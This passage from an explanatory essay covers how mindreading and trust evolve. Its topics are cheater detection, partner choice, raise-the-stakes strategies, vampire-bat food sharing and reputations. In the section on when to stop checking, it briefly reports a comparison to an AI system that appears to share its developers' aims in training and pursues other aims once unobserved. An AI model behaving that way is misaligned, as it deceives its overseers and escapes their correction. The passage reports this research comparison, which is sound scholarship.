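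Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *No interpretation without representation*, argued that a well-designed mind should use the most specialised procedure that fits a problem, so looking for cheats should take priority over general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto reply that comprehension must come first, because a procedure for finding cheats cannot start until the reader has understood that the story involves an exchange.

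Many experiments had also told participants to look for cheats. That turns the puzzle into a sorting task, in which a person only has to pick out the cards that show one of the two features of a cheat. To test how hard such sorting is, 100 Italian students worked on problems of the same form with different categories. When the category was cheating, meaning that a buyer had paid for goods and not received them, 68 percent chose correctly. When it was food that was not Italian, 91 percent did. In another experiment, about farmers trading potatoes for corn, students looked for cheats when asked to find cheats and for completed exchanges when asked to find exchanges, so recognising an exchange did not by itself make them look for cheats.

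This second objection does not apply to the eight versions of the school problem. All the students were asked, in almost the same words, to find out whether anyone had broken the rule, and their performance still depended on the volunteers' motives. The objection about relevance is harder to dismiss. Cosmides and colleagues answer that a breach should seem most relevant when volunteers intend to cheat despite the code numbers, since it would show that the precaution had failed, yet students did worse in that version. But a reader might equally think that the code numbers had made cheating unlikely and so not worth looking for. Unless researchers can measure relevance separately, they can use it to explain either result.

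The versions also differ in the kinds of mistaken assignment they suggest. A mother who cheats for her child will only get a child from Hanover into Grover High. An absent-minded volunteer may also send a child from Grover City to Hanover High, which looks like a mistake although the rule allows it. A student who worries about both will turn over too many cards. On this account, the students who did best were reasoning about motives and didn't need a special procedure for detecting cheats.

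Sperber and Girotto argue that nobody has properly tested the theory of an evolved ability to reason about exchange with the Wason selection task, a card-based reasoning test, but they do not claim that the theory is wrong. People take others' motives into account when someone tells them what those motives are, whether they do so through a specialised procedure or ordinary understanding.

### Did mindreading evolve to support cooperation?

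Barrett and colleagues see the school experiment as support for their broader idea that our ancestors became better mindreaders in many small steps. They favor small steps because they doubt that any single cue could expose a hidden intention. Each step would have helped cooperators avoid a few more cheats, and as cooperation became safer, there would have been more to gain from reading partners well.

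The idea implies that people should care why a partner failed to do his part, as well as whether he failed. Species that cooperate a lot with non-kin should read motives better than closely related species that do not. Within a species, good mindreaders should end up with better partners. The school experiment bears only on the first prediction, and only indirectly, because students did not have to infer the volunteers' intentions.

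Mindreading also helps only those who can act on what they learn. Myagkov and Orbell point out that a player who is stuck with one partner in a single prisoner's dilemma gains nothing by knowing that partner's intentions, because defecting leaves her better off whatever he does. Knowing them becomes useful once she can refuse to play or choose someone else. Mindreading should therefore have evolved together with cooperation mainly where individuals could choose their partners.

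In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates need intelligence chiefly to deal with one another, because social life requires them to anticipate what others will do. Byrne and Whiten developed this idea in 1988 under the name "Machiavellian intelligence", with an emphasis on outwitting other group members. In a passage quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the name leaves out resolving conflicts and exchanging favours, which he said also take a great deal of intelligence.

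A competitor for food has as much reason to hide his plans as a cheat does. Mindreading could therefore have evolved for competition, and people could later have used it for cooperation. Experiments with chimpanzees fit this order fairly well, since chimpanzees often do better at working out what others see or want when competing for food than when someone is trying to help them find it. Barrett and colleagues regard Machiavellian intelligence as a forerunner of their own idea, and the two are compatible if competition produced a basic ability that cooperation then extended. The link between cooperation and deception across primate species fits both ideas.

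The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the ability to share intentions is what distinguishes humans. When two people carry a table through a doorway, each understands what they are trying to do together and adjusts to the other. In his view, this ability evolved because our ancestors came to depend on working together, and it is most useful with a partner who wants to be understood. That would explain why people coordinate easily but are poor at catching liars. His account does not explain how they keep out someone who only pretends to share their intentions.

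In *Mindshaping* (2013), the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki gives mindreading an even smaller role. He argues that people understand one another mostly because they have made one another predictable by teaching, imitating and enforcing norms. The driver does not need to work out what a typical passenger is thinking, because he grew up in a city where people sit in the back, give an address and pay at the end, and he does the same when he is a passenger.

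Zawidzki's view fits the results with faces and conversations better than Barrett and colleagues' does. Most of the students in those experiments cooperated, although others could hardly tell which of them would. If shared norms make most people behave well, a population can do without good judges of intention. Norms raise the share of honest people until, under the acceptance rule, the driver can stop for everyone. But they do not help her where that share remains low, and a robber can pass as honest by following them until he is inside the cab. Barrett and colleagues could also reply that people cannot enforce norms without noticing who breaks them and judging whether he meant to.

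### Simulations of mindreaders and manipulators

Computer simulations can show whether mindreading and cooperation could have evolved together. Orbell, Morikawa and Allen (2002), in *The evolution of political intelligence*, simulated agents with abilities to predict others' behaviour and to manipulate what others could learn about their own. The agents used what they learned to choose between playing a prisoner's dilemma and a game of conflict. These abilities evolved furthest when cooperative games were usually more attractive but conflict was sometimes worthwhile. This suggests that both cooperation and competition may have made people clever, rather than just one of them.

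In *"Machiavellian" Intelligence as a Basis for the Evolution of Cooperative Dispositions*, Orbell, Morikawa and colleagues (2004) then let a tendency to cooperate evolve alongside the same kinds of ability. Selection for mindreading and manipulation allowed cooperation to spread even under unfavourable conditions, and some populations became highly cooperative. Successful agents combined these skills with a strong tendency to cooperate and a modest amount of mistrust. The simulations support Barrett and colleagues' idea as a possibility, but they cannot show that human evolution followed this path.

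Myagkov and Orbell got a less encouraging result in a laboratory experiment in which 234 American students played prisoner's dilemmas for course credit. The students sat in groups, in full view of one another, but could not make promises. In the first five games they were paired at random, and 172 of them never cooperated. In later games they could choose their partners. Cooperators should have been in demand, since a cooperative partner was worth more to everyone.

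Instead, students tended to choose defectors. Those who had cooperated in most of the early games went unchosen on 12 of 54 occasions (22 percent), compared with 7 percent for those who had never cooperated. Students also favoured people who had not cooperated when they picked partners in turn or bid for them in an auction. Only 27 students cooperated in most of the early games, so a few unpopular individuals could have had a large effect.

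Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors were better at manipulating others than others were at reading them. In their model, defectors can have the advantage only if they are more persuasive when lying than cooperators are when telling the truth, and more persuasive than judges are perceptive. But the model counts as manipulation anything that makes people choose defectors. The students sat holding clipboards and had little opportunity to persuade anyone. They may have preferred people who looked attractive or confident, and other research has found that attractiveness is a poor guide to cooperation. The experiment shows that people can choose worse than at random, but the reason remains unclear.

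### How much people think about a partner's incentives

The school problem stated what the volunteers stood to gain. In real dealings people have to think of this for themselves, and often they don't. *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation* (Landes, Howe and Kashima, 2021) distinguishes three levels of mindreading. At the lowest, a person does not try to infer the other's intentions from the situation. At the next, she believes what he signals. At the highest, she compares his signals with his reliability, what he would gain by misleading her, or both. In the paper's four studies, with 962 participants, people used strategies from all three levels.

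When 40 of every 100 people who hail the driver are honest and all 100 promise to behave, believing every promise leaves her 60 worse off than staying at home. If she asks herself whether a robber would make the same promise, she drives on and loses nothing.

Landes and colleagues describe research by Evans and Krueger in which people playing trust games look first at what they themselves could gain or lose, and consider the other player's incentives only if the risk of trusting is low enough. People who find the risk too high refuse without considering those incentives. This saves effort, but it means they also refuse partners who have no reason to cheat.

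People who consider a partner's incentives can still misjudge the partner by counting only money. In Dunning and colleagues' trust games, a player who reasoned only from the payoffs would have expected nothing back, yet most partners returned the money. They presumably had motives the instructions didn't mention, such as guilt or a sense of fairness.

### Does better mindreading make better liars?

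A liar has to work out what his victim believes and what would change her mind, so good mindreaders should be good deceivers. Research with children supports this. In 2015 Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues reported that three-year-olds who had not yet learned to lie in a hiding game started to do so after training in how other people's beliefs work, and did so more than children given other training. But skill at mindreading does not always help people detect deception. Among viewers who watched long clips of *Golden Balls*, those who scored higher on a mindreading test were worse at spotting the contestants who stole.

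Myagkov and Orbell's model suggests that mindreading can support cooperation even if it helps liars as much as their victims, because honest people also have to persuade others. The figures here are invented but follow the model's assumptions. Suppose half of all potential partners are cooperators, and a judge with no skill would accept half of the cooperators and half of the defectors. Everyone then acquires the same skill at reading others and at persuading them. An honest partner's persuasiveness adds to the judge's accuracy, while a liar's exactly cancels it. The last column gives the previous section's condition for cooperators to keep defectors out.

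| Effect of each skill, in percentage points | Cooperators accepted | Defectors accepted | How many times its cost a favour must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 6 |
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 80% | 50% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |

Defectors are as hard to spot in the bottom row of the table as in the top row, but cooperation still becomes easier to sustain because cooperators turn away fewer of one another. If the giver of a favour loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, cooperators can keep defectors out once each skill is worth more than 12.5 points. Mindreading and cooperation could therefore evolve together even if nobody got better at catching liars.

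This depends on honest people being as convincing as liars. If persuasion worked only for liars, a skill worth 20 points would let cooperators recognise one another only 70 percent of the time, and a favour would again have to be worth 3.5 times what the giver gives up. The evidence suggests honest people may be less convincing. Myagkov and Orbell's students preferred defectors, and viewers who heard the *Golden Balls* finalists talk found the thieves at least as believable as the other finalists. Unlike a thief, who knows the outcome depends on persuasion, an honest person may see no need for it.

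Judging motives by incentives has an advantage, because a liar can control his expression more easily than he can change what he stands to gain. But he can still lie about his incentives. A robber might tell the driver that he is a nurse, late for a shift and afraid of losing his job, and he can choose his story better if he understands how she reasons. She is safer relying on facts she knows without his help, such as how much cash she is carrying and whether anyone saw him get in.

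## Building trust in small steps

A grocer who is unsure of a new customer can sell him a loaf of bread on credit and see whether he pays before she lets him run up a monthly bill. She judges him by what he does, and if he cheats her, she loses only a loaf. Two strangers can build trust this way when both start with little at risk and raise the stakes as the other behaves well. But a cheat who expects larger stakes later has a reason to behave well until they arrive.

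### Raising the stakes round by round

In 1998 the biologists Roberts and Sherratt proposed the "raise-the-stakes" strategy for partners who can choose how much to help. *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, by Van den Bergh and Dewitte, describes a player who gives the minimum at first and a little more each time her partner matches or exceeds her gift. If he gives less than she did, she lowers her next gift to match his.

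Suppose each unit she gives lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3. She starts by giving one unit and adds one at a time, up to five.

| Round | Her gift to a partner with the same strategy | Her gift to someone who never gives | Her gift to someone who matches her for three rounds, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
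| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Her total payoff | 30 | −1 | 8 |

A tit-for-tat player who gave five units from the start would earn 50 with a good partner and lose 5 to someone who never gives. Starting with a smaller gift reduces the loss to 1, but the player earns 20 less with a good partner while the stakes are rising.

It also does little against a patient cheat. The man in the last column takes 12 from her in round 4. If he had matched her again, he would have got 8 and could then have taken 15 in round 5. While the stakes are rising and the chance of another round is at least one in three, someone who plans to cheat once and leave does better to wait.

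Van den Bergh and Dewitte tested how people respond to a partner who gives slightly too little. In each of ten rounds, 57 students could keep ten coins or donate some of them, and the experimenters doubled any donation. The partner was really a computer program. One program returned whatever the student had given in the previous round, and students gave it more and more. Another returned one coin fewer than that, and students gradually gave it less, so that they ended up with about as much as the program did (131.9 coins against 131.1). The students began with a medium-sized gift, whereas Roberts and Sherratt's strategy begins with the smallest one.

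In half of the games, a message warned the students that a faulty network might alter their choices. Barrett and, separately, Cosmides and Tooby had predicted that people would be more forgiving when a low gift might be a mistake. Instead, the students became more cautious with both programs. This may not have been a fair test of the prediction, because the students had no way to tell a mistake from a deliberate slight, and a program that undercut them every time hardly looked accidental.

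### How fast the stakes can rise

In *Starting small and renegotiation*, the economist Joel Watson (1999) asked how quickly two partners, each unsure of the other, can raise the stakes without encouraging cheats to wait. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, simplify this to one truster and one partner. In each round the truster sets the stake, and the partner either cooperates or ends the relationship by betraying her. Some partners would rather cooperate forever at a given stake than betray her once at that stake. The rest will betray her sooner or later, and she cannot tell which kind of partner she has.

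Suppose that a gain in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same gain now, and that a cheat gets 20 times as much from a betrayal as from a round of cooperation at the same stake. With a stake of 1, he can betray her now for 20. He can also cooperate for 1 and betray her next round at a stake of *s*, which is worth 0.9 × 20*s*, or 18*s*, to him today. He betrays her now only if:

20 > 1 + 18*s*, or *s* < 1.056

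If the stake will rise by more than 5.6 percent, he waits.

| Gain from betrayal, compared with a round of cooperation | Fastest rise that will not make the cheat wait | Rounds needed to raise the stake tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1.9% | 126 |
| 20 times | 5.6% | 43 |
| 40 times | 8.3% | 29 |

The greediest cheats give themselves away first, because they lose most by postponing. The hardest to expose are those who are only slightly too tempted to be trusted. (With these figures, anyone who would gain less than 10 times as much by betrayal prefers to cooperate for good.)

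In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson found that good partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first. A low first stake alone does not explain this. Suppose that 10 of every 100 partners are good, and that a betrayal costs the truster five times the stake and gains the cheat 20 times the stake. If all 90 cheats betray her at a first stake of 1, she loses 450. Each good partner can bring her at most 20 in the long run, because if the later rounds were worth more, the cheats would have waited for them too. The good partners therefore bring her at most 200, and a smaller first stake would reduce the loss and the gain in the same proportion.

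She can still come out ahead if the cheats leave a few at a time, as they may if some are greedier than others. Those still waiting to betray her benefit her in the meantime. If a tenth of her remaining partners betray her in each round, then in the first round she gains 1 from each of 90 partners and loses 5 to each of the other ten, for a net gain of 40. After about 22 rounds, only the good partners are left.

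All this works only if the truster keeps to a slow schedule. Once the last cheat has left, she and her partner would both like to go straight to the full stake, but a cheat who expects this will wait until then to cheat. Watson found in his 2002 paper that good and bad partners separate quickly in the most efficient outcomes, unlike in the 1999 paper, where partners can revise their plans as they go.

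Raising the stakes suddenly can hurt cooperation even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), groups played a game in which each member contributed either a fixed sum or nothing, and contributions paid off only if everyone made one. When the stakes rose gradually over the first six rounds, 61.1 percent of groups succeeded by the twelfth and last round. Only 33.3 percent did when the stakes stayed low for six rounds and then jumped, and 16.7 percent when they were high from the start. A player who withholds his contribution in this game cannot profit from the others', so the result concerns players' confidence in one another, not deceit. Small steps may achieve less where cheating does pay. Ye and colleagues describe a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which starting small worked best, but cooperation was still low in the high-stake round.

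### Vampire bats that groom before they share food

Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, which uses up food the donor needs, whereas grooming takes little effort. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) brought together 27 wild females from two places in Panama about 215 kilometres apart. They kept some of the strangers in pairs or groups of four, and later housed nearly all the bats together, along with 14 born in captivity. To prompt food sharing, they withheld food from one bat for a night and a day, then returned it to its fed companions for an hour and filmed them, repeating this hundreds of times over 15 months.

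Wild female bats began to groom in 78 percent of the possible new relationships between them, but to share food in only 16 percent, counting each direction separately. In 40 percent of all the new food-sharing pairs, the researchers had seen the two bats groom each other before they shared food, compared with 12 percent expected if the order were random. A bat groomed its future donor more and more until the donor first fed it, and then the rate levelled off. Grooming of bats that never became donors stayed low. Among strangers that came to share food, those in groups of two or four took 18 days on average, while those in the large group, where they also had old companions to turn to, took 232 days.

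Carter and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that animals form relationships by raising the stakes. They can rule out that bats just groomed and fed whoever was closest, because the link between grooming and food was, if anything, stronger in the small cages, where all the bats were close together. But two bats that were only losing their fear of each other would also groom more and later share food, without either checking whether the other returned favours.

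To show that bats test their partners, researchers would have to stop one bat from returning a favour and see whether the other then gave less. Carter and colleagues say that this experiment is still needed. For now, the data show that bigger favours tend to follow smaller ones between particular bats, which we would expect whether the bats were testing each other or just becoming more familiar. People also start small with partners they don't suspect of deceiving them. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models two partners who hide nothing from each other but don't know how well their partnership will work.

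### What a good record proves

Conduct is better evidence of intent than appearance because it is harder to fake. A robber posing as a passenger can wear the same suit to every robbery, but he has to pay for each honest ride he fakes. In a trust-game study by Rezlescu and colleagues, players gave far more weight to a partner's record than to his face. People judging strangers also predicted their choices better after seeing a single round of play.

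The driver learns less from a good ride if robbers often behave well too. If a robber has probability *v* of behaving well on each ride, each good ride multiplies the odds that a passenger is honest by 1/*v*. Suppose she starts out 20 percent sure that he is honest. If robbers behave well on half of their rides, five good rides make her 89 percent sure. If they behave well on 80 percent of them, she is only 43 percent sure. If they always behave well until she is carrying a lot of cash, she stays 20 percent sure no matter how many good rides she gives him before then.

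Small stakes make this problem worse, because almost anyone can be good when little is at stake. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* compares people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 yen with their choices in games with several different stakes.

| Choice in the 1,000-yen game | Cooperation at low stakes | At medium stakes | At high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
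| Cooperated fully (40 people) | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Did not cooperate at all (151 people) | 71.5% | 49% | 24.5% |

Among these 191 people, 21 percent were full cooperators. Someone who saw one of them cooperate at low stakes could raise the estimated chance that this person was a full cooperator only to 25 percent, compared with 47 percent after seeing the same choice at high stakes. The tests that are safest for a cautious truster therefore give her the least information about whom to trust.

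People may also judge how tempting a sum is by comparing it with other sums. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that *Golden Balls* contestants stole more often when the jackpot was large relative to the most it could have been. If a lender starts at £100 and doubles the loan after every repayment, the eighth loan is £12,800, which is more than the first seven combined. A borrower who planned to default from the start therefore has good reason to repay those seven first.

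A good record is also unreliable when both sides can foresee their last meeting, as with the robber who pays until his final ride. The problem is worse when only the cheat knows that a meeting will be the last. A regular passenger who is leaving the city tomorrow has the same record tonight as he had last week, but he no longer has anything to gain by keeping it good.

### When to stop checking

Checking on a partner takes time and effort, so people who trust one another check less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduced checking. Its trusting player checks her partner every round until his good moves outnumber his bad ones by three. After that she cooperates and checks only one round in four, at random. If she catches him cheating, she goes back to checking every round and copying what he does.

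In their main examples, the game lasts 50 rounds on average, and a player gives up a quarter of her gain from a round of mutual cooperation each time she checks. In the usual exchange of favours, that gain is 2, so she gives up 0.5 per check. Checking in all 50 rounds would mean giving up 25. The trusting player checks about 15 times and gives up 7.4, which is 17.6 less.

What she risks is a partner who behaves well until she trusts him and then cheats every time. She would have caught him at once if she had kept checking. With one check in four, he cheats her four times on average before she notices, so trusting him costs her three extra favours. If she then drops him, and a fraction *q* of partners are like him, it pays to stop checking when:

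17.6(1 − *q*) > 3*q*, or *q* < 85%

With stakes this low, she should relax even if most of her partners would take advantage of her. If she lost 30 instead of 1 with each betrayal, she should relax only if fewer than about 16 percent of them would.

The deceiver does badly in this setting, getting 6 in the first three rounds and 12 from cheating, while an honest partner gets close to 100 over the whole game. This helps explain why, in Perret and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, trusting players remained common even when deceivers were present, and cooperation was more frequent than when players could neither trust nor deceive. Trust also made players more tolerant of mistakes. A player who isn't checking doesn't retaliate when a partner slips, whereas two tit-for-tat players can retaliate for many rounds after a single mistake.

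Players can trust too much, however. When they checked only one round in 25, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, and by the paper's formula a deceiver would get away with about 21 rounds of cheating. The simulated deceiver is simple. It cheats as soon as it is trusted, whether or not a better chance is coming. Perret and colleagues leave cleverer deceivers to later work. They compare the simple one to an AI system that seems to share its developers' aims during training and pursues different aims once nobody is watching closely.

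### Reputations, real and borrowed

Starting small with every newcomer can keep people honest even where nobody knows anyone's past. Hua and Watson attribute this idea to a 1996 model by Ghosh and Ray, in which cheats can leave and find new partners who have never heard of them. In the raise-the-stakes example, a man who has reached the top stake gains 10 a round. Cheating once would get him 15, which is 5 more, but he would then have to start again with someone new. He would earn 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the next four rounds, 20 less than if he had stayed. If strangers trusted each other fully from the first meeting, he would lose nothing by moving on.

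Honest newcomers give up the same 20. A reputation can spare them this loss, because a driver who hears from a colleague that a man has paid for fifty rides can treat those rides almost as if she had driven him herself.

She then has to trust the report. Perret and colleagues point out that checking whether a seller's reviews are genuine can take a lot of time, and that language models may make convincing fakes easier to produce. Like any other signal, a good record gives her no reason to stop once too many robbers can get one. Someone who vouches for a friend may also be mistaken, or may get a share of the proceeds.

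A cheat can also use someone else's genuine record. If a robber orders a taxi with a stolen phone, the driver sees the owner's fifty good rides, and she would have to know what the owner looks like to notice the switch. A cheat with a bad record can instead change names and return as a newcomer with no record. Drivers who know this have to be wary of all newcomers, including the honest ones.

### When there is no small first step

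Lenders can often split what they risk into smaller amounts. Ye and colleagues mention microfinance institutions that start with small loans to a group and lend more once every member has repaid. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* suggests a similar approach for two rivals who would each have to put a million dollars into a joint project. They could put in $10 each, then another $10, and so on, so that a cheat would give up a large future gain for $10. If they know which payment is the last, either may still be tempted to cheat on it, but neither can lose more than $10 to the other. This works only if they can delay the project until each has made 100,000 payments.

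Some loans are useless unless made in full. A borrower who needs a ship cannot prove himself with a tenth of one, and his record with small sums is weak evidence of what he will do with a large one. Hua and Watson show that a truster who can choose only between full trust and none will never trust anyone if good partners are rare enough.

When the driver picks up a stranger, she can protect her fare by asking for all of it in advance, or half in advance and half on arrival, but she cannot split the risk of being attacked into small steps. A ride of two streets puts her within reach of a passenger's knife just as a ride across the city does.
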